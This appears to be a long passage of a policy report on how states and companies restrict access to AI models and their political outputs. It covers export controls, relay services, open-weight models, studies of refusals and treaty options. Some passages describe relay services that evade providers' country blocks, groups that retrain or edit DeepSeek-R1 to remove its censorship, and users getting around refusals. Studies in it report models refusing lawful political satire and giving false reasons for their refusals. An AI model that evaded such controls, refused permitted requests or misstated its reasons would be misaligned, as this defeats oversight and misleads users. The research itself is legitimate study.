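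The letter applied to the third and broadest target, use of the model. This went against the department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that remote use of software was not an export so long as the user received no source code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the power already existed.

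Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best reply, which relies on distillation. A rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might amount to releasing the technology a little at a time. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. That comparison seems to me the strongest point against the letter.

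One of the provisions Commerce cited also concerns military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, which is a weak basis for shutting out a law firm in Toronto. In its lawsuit, Legion also argues that a model's outputs are informational materials, which American sanctions law protects from embargo. That protection is in a different statute from the one Commerce used, so the argument may not help Legion. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

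### The release framework and the companies' own lists

An executive order of 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter, had created a voluntary scheme under which developers show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On 26 June, with Fable still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. It released the model widely after officials approved this in July.

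The administration completed the scheme's detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, since every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration on most things, but its reasoning is sound here, because a company that can lose its product in 90 minutes is likely to agree to a review first. The secrecy makes matters worse for foreigners, who cannot find out what would make the government withhold a model from them.

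Companies also withhold models without a government order. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of supported countries that exclude China, Russia and Iran. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking requests to its programming interface from unsupported regions. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary lost access too.

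Companies sometimes withhold a service because of the receiving state's law. Google launched its chatbot Bard in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the European Union until July, after the Irish data protection authority said it had not received enough information. The effect on users was much like that of a block, although no European government had ordered one.

After a private company refused service, governments agreed in 1906 to make coast stations accept messages from any ship, whatever equipment it carried. No treaty imposes a comparable duty on providers of AI models. Such a treaty would be hard to write because a government worried about cyberattacks wants its companies to be able to refuse some customers.

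The June order frightened customers who had assumed that an American service would stay available. According to an article in Lawfare, the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models. French politicians had reacted similarly in 1899, when British censorship of the African cables made them want their own cable network.

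### Relay services

A relay service gets around the country lists. Its operator opens accounts with an American AI company, usually through an address or firm abroad, and resells access in China. A programmer in Shenzhen sends a request to the relay's server, which forwards it under the relay's account and sends back the answer. The American company sees a customer in, for example, Singapore. Smuggled Starlink terminals in Iran, with subscriptions registered to foreign addresses, work in much the same way.

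Nobody has a reliable count of these services. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) also gives a much lower figure of more than 10,800. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) describes a shadow market that cryptocurrency payments help to sustain, but Chainalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for tracing such payments. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) mentions reports that two large firms, Ant Group and ByteDance, reached Claude more subtly, through overseas entities and cloud services, and that Anthropic responded with stricter detection.

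The Chinese government also objects to relays. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned developers that relays could expose them to privacy breaches and illicit trade in their data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The risk is real, because a relay operator can read and keep every request, including a company's source code. The ministry also has an obvious interest in keeping people away from models that China has not approved. Two weeks after the warning, China News Service's *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* (2026) described relay stations as facing a clean-up "storm".

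Relays weaken the supplier's control more than the receiving state's. An American company can close suspicious accounts, but relay operators can open new ones, and the company has no authority over resellers in China. Chinese officials can find the people who advertise, host and pay for the service. The American and Chinese governments would therefore both benefit from cooperating against relays, but each would be helping the other strengthen a restriction it objects to.

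### Open-weight models

DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model under a permissive licence ten days before Italy's order. The order covered the company's own service, so anyone in Italy could still download the weights or use a copy hosted by an American or European firm.

This didn't necessarily defeat the purpose of the order. The Garante was concerned about what happened to Italians' data, and a copy running in Milan sends none of it to China. Privacy regulators may prefer open-weight models for this reason. A government that objects to a model's answers is in a much weaker position, because whoever hosts the copy controls what it answers and can retrain it to remove refusals the developer built in.

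Receiving states keep some control over large models because few people can afford the hardware to run the strongest ones at home. Most people use a hosting company instead, which the state can locate and whose licence it can often revoke. China's registration rule, for example, applies to whoever offers the service to the public, no matter who trained the model. China has also blocked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, since 2023, although Chinese sites carry many of the same models. States can do little to control smaller open-weight models, which run on an ordinary laptop.

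Suppliers lose much of their control over a model when they release its weights. The Commerce Department could withdraw Fable because it ran only on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could have withdrawn a model whose weights people had already downloaded. A licence can forbid use in certain places, but it depends on users obeying it. Meta, for example, withheld rights to some of its Llama models from people and companies based in the European Union.

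A supplying state that wants to control open weights has to act before publication. The American framework does not do so. It covers closed models and expressly does not restrict open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). China may be moving the other way. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*, reported in July that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their models. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models, so a Chinese decision to stop publishing new versions would affect users in many countries, though they would keep the versions they had.

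The United States has also considered restricting AI models as a receiving state. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The order would have applied to hosting companies but not to a person running a Chinese model such as Qwen on a laptop. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. By August 2026 the administration had not decided how to treat Chinese open models.

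## Evidence that speech restrictions spread through AI models, 2025 to 2026

A telegraph censor could act only on messages that entered, left or crossed the country. Blocks on foreign AI models are limited in the same way, and people in Australia could still use Grok while Indonesia was blocking it. A restriction built into a model could affect people in many countries because they all use the same model. If someone in Brisbane asks an American model for a flyer against the king of Thailand and the model refuses, a Thai restriction may have affected a lawful Australian protest without any Thai official doing anything. Researchers have found clear differences in how models treat different governments but have had much more trouble explaining them.

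### The Oversight Board's test

The Oversight Board is a group of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions. Its money comes from a trust that Meta funded but does not control. In July 2026 it published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Researchers queried the models in English through programming interfaces, from an internet address in Australia. The models ran mainly on American servers, and the researchers switched off the cloud companies' own content filters.

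Each model received seven requests. Two asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader, and two asked for material that justified or satirised violence. The requests targeted a named person, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general in each of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers made every request five times and collected 13,524 answers. They identified refusals with software that agreed with human reviewers 97 per cent of the time.

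The models refused 14 per cent of the requests for criticism in the permissive places and 34 per cent in the restrictive ones. There was no such gap for the other requests. In both groups, the models declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time and refused nearly all the requests about violence.

The average conceals large differences between models. The Board's text gives rates for eight of the ten.

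| Model | Criticism refused, permissive places | Criticism refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Models refused requests about China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia most often, according to a New Humanitarian article that CounterVortex republished. Taiwan, whose speech laws are permissive, came fifth, ahead of Turkey, so refusals do not follow the law closely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan, eight months after the Turkish court's order against Grok. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, against 7.5 per cent for the other permissive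 places. Taiwan's law cannot explain that gap, but the model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because so much writing about the island concerns China's claim to it.

Models often gave wrong reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write four of five flyers against Erdoğan, and one reply stated that it could not target any political figure "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it declined to criticise the Thai king, but the Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show what caused a refusal.

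A refusal might also protect the user. The models probably had no indication that the request came from Australia, and a person in Bangkok who hands out a flyer against the king can go to prison. When models advised against protesting, 57 per cent of the answers about restrictive countries mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent of those about permissive countries. But a model could write the flyer and warn the user of the danger, leaving them to decide whether to hand it out.

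The study covered only ten places and two kinds of critical request, so its estimate of the gap is imprecise. The Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 27. The study did not test chatbots as the public uses them, languages other than English, or users in different countries. The Board could not say whether the gap came from training data, developers' later adjustments to the models, deliberate restrictions or some mixture.

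### State media in the training data

Models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Governments that control their press influence what this text contains. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) examined whether this affects American models.

The researchers assembled about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the authorities had scripted or selected, then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, nearly 24 per cent matched. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those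 sites would leave most of the matching documents in the training data.

To test the effect, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2, an open-weight model, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a smaller effect in the same direction. The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in ChatGPT or Claude, because commercial developers do not train models this way and the text a model is trained on last can have an outsized influence.

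The researchers therefore put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions not about China, they picked the Chinese answer about as often as chance would predict, so Chinese answers were not simply more positive about everything. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that when the researchers asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition.

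The pattern extended beyond China. In 37 countries that are home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language, the researchers compared answers in that language with answers in English. The less free the press, the more the local-language answers favoured those in power. One co-author, Messing, repeated the test on current models in 38 countries and found a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and favourable answers. But press freedom is correlated with many other factors, and the researchers acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone.

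Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same team, reports no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the models, though the team expects them to try. The censors were trying to influence Chinese readers, and the effect on American models seems to have been a by-product.

This effect depends on the language of the question, not the user's location. Someone asking in Chinese from Vancouver gets the more favourable answer, while someone in Beijing who can reach the model and asks in English largely avoids the effect. The *Nature* study measured how favourable the answers were, whereas the Board's main finding concerned refusals in English, so neither confirms the other. The *Nature* study's mechanism also poorly explains the Board's result, because English text about Saudi Arabia or China contains plenty of criticism.

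### Censorship in Chinese models

Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content, so researchers know what to test for. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

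Pan and Xu tried to rule out other explanations. The gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between Chinese and English questions to the same model, which suggests that training text was not the main cause. The two groups of models were much closer on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not just weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested that predated the 2023 rules, refused least. This is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, but ChatGLM also came from an academic project, and one model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause.

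Such comparisons depend heavily on which models researchers choose. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared four Chinese and four American models on political and other harmful requests. The gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for the others, but about a quarter of random regroupings of the models would produce a difference at least that large. Leaving out the two most permissive American models eliminated the difference. This does not conflict with Pan and Xu's result, because they asked questions about Chinese politics, while the political requests in this study were for help with things such as rigging an election.

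Liu and colleagues then used a stronger design, writing requests for help with peaceful political activity and changing only the location, which was a Chinese, American or invented city. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the city was in China. They also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help express an opinion, even when the gathering would support the government. Earlier research found the same priority in Chinese censorship of social media, which often leaves criticism up but removes calls to gather.

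Counting refusals can also miss censorship when the test is only in English, as the Board's was. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of the study's sensitive questions in English, with detailed and accurate history, but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Small tests can also overstate how widespread censorship is. The study's first screen, which used eight items, suggested that non-Chinese companies' models also treated topics sensitive to the Communist Party differently, but the effect turned out to be concentrated in Chinese companies' models.

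Some of the censorship remains when people abroad run a Chinese model themselves. The Board tested DeepSeek's open weights on Google's cloud service, where the company had no control over the answers. DeepSeek-V3 favoured China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of the opinions it gave about them. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 per cent of its answers about China but only 2 per cent of those about Turkey. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that R1's censorship also passes to smaller models that developers train on its answers.

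People with the necessary skills can remove much of R1's censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that retrained R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, or edited the parameters most associated with censorship. The altered models refused less often and kept most of their reasoning ability. A company that builds a customer service tool on the original weights may never notice that it needs to remove the censorship.

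### Telling the causes apart

A model might refuse to criticise a foreign ruler because of its training data, a company's caution about the law, an instruction required by law, or a general reluctance to attack named people. Each cause should produce different evidence.

| Cause | What researchers would expect to see | Test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A bias that varies with the language of the question and exists before the developer teaches the model to refuse | Train otherwise identical models with and without the suspect text |
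| Company legal caution | Refusals that follow speech laws in many countries | Set the same request in invented countries with and without a law against insulting the ruler |
| Instruction by law | Refusals on one government's forbidden subjects, starting when its rules do | Compare versions from before and after the rules, and examine official orders |
| Reluctance to attack named people | Similar refusal rates for Trump and Xi Jinping, and fewer refusals when the target is an office | Change only the target |

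One experiment could combine most of these tests. Researchers would send the same requests to a model before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches it how to respond and what to refuse, varying only the country, its law, the target and the language. A gap that existed before post-training would suggest that the pretraining data caused it, while one that appeared afterward would suggest that the developer's choices did. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models whose makers publish both versions, but they would need the company's help to test Claude or ChatGPT. The Board varied the target between people and offices but did not analyse the difference in this first study.

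The existing results allow only cautious guesses about why models refuse requests. Legal requirements best explain the Chinese models' refusals, which cluster on subjects that Chinese rules restrict and depend on whether a request concerns China. GPT-5.2 refused about as often for both groups of countries, which looks like general reluctance. Google's two models probably learned from similar text and face the same laws, yet one refused 30 per cent of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none, so the difference most likely arose in post-training. Company policy can also change quickly. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* reports that vague company rules often led to unjustified refusals in early 2024, and that some models had become more open by April 2025.

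Experiments on a model's answers cannot show whether a restriction came from the company's own caution or from a private government request. A model trained not to mock the Thai king behaves the same way whether the idea came from the company's lawyers or from a ministry in Bangkok. Only documents or witnesses could settle the question. Asare-Kyei, a member of the Board, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026) that the Board sought such documents through freedom of information requests in five countries, and that all five requests failed. None of these studies shows that a government told an American company what its model should refuse, but there is little public information that would reveal it.

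### Why a refusal leaves nothing to report

The ITU Constitution's notification duty applies when a state stops a telegram. When an AI model refuses a request, the network has delivered both the request and the reply. A refusal would therefore not trigger the duty, even if governments extended it from telegrams to internet traffic.

It is also unclear who would give the notice. The Chinese regulator approved DeepSeek's service before launch, but it never sees requests sent to a copy of the model in Virginia. The telegraph clauses place the duty on states, so it would not fall on an American company that trained its model to be cautious.

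Users often cannot report the problem either. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the person who asked sees a refusal. Pan and Xu add that a chatbot nearly always replies, if only with an apology or a false statement, which makes the censorship less obvious than a blocked page. DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong, but a tourist would probably have assumed that the software was faulty.

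The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or a government request has influenced an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. A company could do this for rules it wrote and requests it received, but not for a bias its model absorbed from millions of web pages, because the company may not know the bias is there.

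## What each treaty model would mean for an agreement on AI outputs

The only international treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, which also produced the 1989 television convention. Its parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has no rule on what a model may refuse or on who may use a model from abroad.

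The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the treaty's text. It defines an AI system as one that generates outputs such as "content", which includes a chatbot's answers. In the preamble, the signatories oppose the repressive use of AI, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices". A preamble creates no duties, but lawyers use it to interpret the articles. Article 5 requires each party to take measures that seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. A government could probably rely on this article to make companies disclose which political requests their models refuse. Article 14, on remedies, would be less useful because it covers only human rights violations, and a private company does not normally commit one by declining to write a flyer.

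The convention leaves governments a lot of room. They need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so long as those activities respect international law. Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the main obligations to them in full, while Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures" and the EU has said it will rely on its AI Act. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act also binds foreign providers whose systems' results affect people in the EU.

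Article 16 requires each party to assess whether to ban uses of AI that it "considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. As under the ITU's stoppage clause, each state decides for itself whether the grounds are met, but these grounds are narrower because a breach of national law alone is not enough.

The convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. China, Russia and India had not signed. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification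 does not count towards those three.

### Declarations

The other texts governments have agreed on are not binding. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics has the support of 193 countries, but they apply it voluntarily. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026, lets governments discuss AI but cannot make rules.

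France published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), opens with a shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all". That wording is closer to a promise of access than anything in the Council of Europe's convention, but it does not oblige any state or company to supply AI to anyone.

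On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Governments would still have to decide whether such a framework should cover AI outputs.

### Drafts that limit development

Most researchers who have drafted AI treaties leave outputs alone and limit how companies build models. The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that fears that AI far smarter than people would cause human extinction. Under this proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval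 for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover a new model trained with that much computation, but people could keep using existing models.

The draft has no rule on what models may output, but it restricts some research on AI methods, which presumably means restricting publication too. Inspectors would also monitor computer chips to see whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. They could in principle do this without reading anyone's conversations. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course carries more.

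Other drafts differ mainly in where they set the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. It also proposes a treaty that would let a network of government AI safety institutes audit large models and pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, would start far higher, at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP combined with proven capabilities. It proposes only a few binding rules, on loss of control over AI and on its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Technical cooperation, such as shared testing methods, would be voluntary. Each state would keep control of everything else, expressly including "content governance". The paper models this on the response to the 2008 financial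 crisis, when governments agreed common standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest of banking to national regulators.

### Six models and two requests

Suppose insulting the president is a crime in one country. A teacher there uses a chatbot run by a company in a second country, where such insults are lawful. People in a third country use the same chatbot. The teacher asks it for a satirical pamphlet about the president. Another user in the teacher's country asks it for help making a biological weapon.

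No treaty applies the six older models to AI outputs, so any account of how they would work is an extrapolation from telegrams, broadcasts and satellites.

| Model | Who decides | Who enforces | Who is told | Users in third countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and notify | The user's government, message by message | Its network operators | The company's government | Unaffected, unless their traffic crosses the blocking state |
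| Origin-state duty | The treaty's drafters, then the company's government | The company, on its government's orders | Nobody, unless the treaty requires it | Get the same refusals as everyone else |
| Prior consent | The user's government, before launch | The company and its government | The user's government | Unaffected, unless the company builds one model to suit the strictest government |
| Country-of-origin control | The company's government, within agreed minimum rules | The same government; the user's may suspend the service in listed cases | The company, its government and a joint body | Get the same service |
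| Content exclusion | Each government and company for itself | National authorities | Nobody | Depend on the company's policy |
| Authorisation with remote disabling | The user's government, for the service as a whole | The company | The company and its government | May lose access by mistake if the company gets their location wrong |

### The pamphlet

Under stop and notify, the president's officials would have to block the chatbot for everyone, since they cannot read an encrypted connection. If negotiators extended the old duty to internet traffic, the company's government would receive a notice, but the teacher would see only a page that failed to load. Under the 1865 treaty, by contrast, a state that stopped a telegram had to tell the sender. The teacher could still try a virtual private network or download an open-weight model, and the block would not affect anyone outside the country.

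Under a treaty based on authorisation with remote disabling, users could not get around a restriction with a virtual private network, because the company itself would have to find the country's users and cut them off. AI companies often know roughly where a customer is from payment details, phone numbers and network addresses. The ITU's radio board held that a satellite operator able to locate unlicensed terminals must disable them, and a government could ask for the same rule for AI companies. It could then refuse to license the service without having to mention the pamphlet.

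However, the legal basis would be weaker than in the Starlink case, because a chatbot has no transmitter in the country for the government to license. It reaches users through their own phones or computers.

Prior consent would probably produce a chatbot that works but will not mock the president. The government would make that refusal a condition when the company negotiated its launch, and the teacher might never learn why the chatbot declined. A filter applied only to users in that country would not affect users elsewhere, but training the refusal into a single model would spread it to every country where the company offers that model. A small country that demanded this might lose the service, while large markets have the most power to change what users elsewhere receive. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how European rules spread to countries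 that had little part in writing them.

An origin-state duty would do the most damage to satire. A ban on false statements, like the one in the 1936 broadcasting convention, should not cover a pamphlet that nobody reads as fact. But the convention also banned broadcasts that incited people against a state's internal order, and a president's lawyers could claim that any pamphlet calling for a protest does this. Officials in the company's country would then have to judge incitement in a foreign language and a political system they barely know. If they told the company to make the model refuse, an exile in the third country would get the same refusal. The United States could hardly accept such a duty under its constitution, which is also why it stayed out of the 1936 convention.

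Country-of-origin control would in theory help the teacher most, because the president's government would have to admit the chatbot and could suspend it only on listed grounds. But a government that imprisons people for insulting the president would be unlikely to sign such a treaty. Even if it did, the rule would protect only the company's service, and the police could still arrest the teacher for handing out the pamphlet.

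A content exclusion would not change the current situation. The government could block the chatbot under its own law, and the company could write its own policy on mocking presidents. As the Oversight Board's test showed, whether the teacher got a pamphlet would depend largely on which company's chatbot they asked.

### The weapon

The user's government is badly placed to deal with the second request. It cannot read the conversation, and the people in danger may live in another country. A government could keep a telegram from its addressee by stopping it, but a user whose chatbot is blocked can try another.

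The notice is the useful part of stop and notify in this case. Under the telegraph rule, other states learned that a message had been blocked, but here they would want to know that someone had tried to get help with a weapon. The Paris Call's shared alerts would be a step towards this, and Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists faster alerts among the measures that participants in the French president's Paris talks supported. An alert that names the user is riskier than one that describes the method, because biology students also ask alarming questions and a government could use the alert to find someone it was already looking for.

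Prior consent lets a government inspect a model's safeguards before its own people can use the model. But a neighbouring country that doesn't care about safeguards can let in a model with weaker ones, and a pathogen made with that model's help can spread across the border.

An origin-state duty suits this request best, because the company's government can require in advance that the model refuse it. The refusal would apply to users everywhere, which is useful here even though the same reach harmed the satirist. The duty also has a basis in existing law. Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges all states to prohibit private groups from making such weapons and anyone from assisting them. It isn't settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as assistance, but governments would be extending a ban they have already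 accepted.

Few governments would have to agree at first, because few have companies that build the strongest models. The 1936 broadcasting treaty failed mainly because the worst offenders, which found hostile broadcasts useful, stayed out. By contrast, the US and Chinese governments have no obvious reason to want chatbots that help strangers make weapons.

The duty would still have gaps. Users find ways around refusals, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5, and stricter filters also block harmless work. An open-weight model needs a check before its developer publishes it.

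*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes carrying out such a duty in software by designing AI agents to follow instructions except where this would breach a particular treaty. The proposal covers only agents that governments use, so applying it to a public chatbot would go beyond it. One advantage over company policies would be that anyone could read the rule the model was following. The model would still have to decide whether a question about a virus came from a vaccine researcher.

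Under country-of-origin control, the result depends on the minimum rules. If they include weapons safeguards, the model works much like an origin-state duty, except that the receiving state can also suspend a dangerous service. The 1989 television directive allowed 15 days for a settlement before suspension. That would be far too slow for AI, so an AI version would need immediate suspension with review afterwards. Companies might also move to the country with the laxest supervision. One answer, proposed by Robert Trager and others in 2023, is for an international body to certify countries instead of companies, and for states to refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries.

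A treaty that excludes content could not require a model to withhold instructions for a weapon, because those instructions are content in any ordinary sense. Drafters can avoid this problem by regulating the model's size or abilities instead, as both Stauffacher and Scher et al. do. But a small model that gives a dangerous answer may then fall below the threshold, and small models keep getting better.

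A company can remotely disable one account or an entire model within minutes of finding a flaw, but it may have to cut off everyone to exclude some users, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Nobody can remotely disable a copy that a user has already downloaded.

### Does a blocking clause bring in more members?

Supporters of a stoppage clause in an AI treaty can point to the ITU, which now has 194 members and has always had such a clause in its treaties. A government that fears foreign chatbots might sign an agreement on weapons if it kept the right to block everything else. Stauffacher makes a version of this argument when he leaves content to national discretion.

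The objection to a blocking clause is that governments can already block AI outputs, as the blocks on Grok showed, so the clause would give them nothing new. Countries seem to stay out of agreements for other reasons. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the main international AI initiatives, and he thinks access to the technology will decide whether they join a binding one. Okolo and Raji blame a lack of money, infrastructure and influence. UNESCO's recommendation won the support of 193 countries without a blocking clause because it was not binding.

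A supporter of the clause could reply that if states promised their people access to foreign models, some would want to write down the exceptions, as the telegraph states did when they promised everyone the right to correspond. That seems right, but the argument applies only to treaties that promise access. A treaty that just bans help with weapons has little need for the clause.

A right to leave can also reassure states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to prefer agreements with a plausible way out, and thinks states are more likely to violate a treaty that preserves too little sovereignty. An exit clause also has the advantage that a government cannot use it to censor anyone.

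### Does it give censorship a legal footing?

Iran's ambassador relied on the ITU Constitution when he asserted a sovereign right to regulate telecommunications. A new treaty with a similar clause would give governments a text to cite that deals specifically with AI. Users and foreign governments might then find it harder to argue that a block was illegitimate.

This worry is easy to overstate. Governments that censor have rarely needed a treaty to justify it, and the Covenant's limits still apply when a clause only reserves a power.

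In the Starlink dispute, Iran could not enforce its ban on terminals by itself, but Norway's duty to cooperate helped it. An AI treaty that required companies to disable users, or required other governments to make them do so, would give a censor help it cannot get now. Negotiators could let each state block AI outputs within its own territory without requiring anyone else to help.

A narrow clause might improve on the present law. If it required states to give reasons and notice for blocking, and took precedence over the ITU's clause for AI services, a state that joined would have less freedom to block than it has today. Governments that censor heavily would probably stay out for that reason.

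### Can a treaty cover weapons and leave opinion alone?

Stauffacher's plan depends on separating extreme risks from everything else. This looks easy for biological weapons, because governments have already defined and banned them, and researchers can test whether a model helps someone make one. Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's suggestion of a randomised trial to test whether AI enables people without expertise to make such a weapon. Nobody could design an equivalent trial for harm to a nation's image.

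Other categories are harder to keep narrow. Scholefield and colleagues quote a list of dangerous capabilities that safety researchers want to test for, including "persuasion & manipulation" and "political strategy" as well as cyberattacks and weapons acquisition. The researchers have good reasons, since an AI that manipulates people could escape its owners' control. But a satirical pamphlet is also persuasion, and a government could argue that a treaty against manipulative AI covers it.

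Some official documents already use the word "safety" this broadly. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Beijing-based organisation with foreign contributors, presents China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which require models to uphold "core socialist values", as a way to reduce risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Okolo and Raji describe an African Union strategy that counts "risks to African values" among the main dangers of AI, including misinformation and the erosion of cultural identity. Many people would share those concerns, but a censor could use the same wording to justify restrictions.

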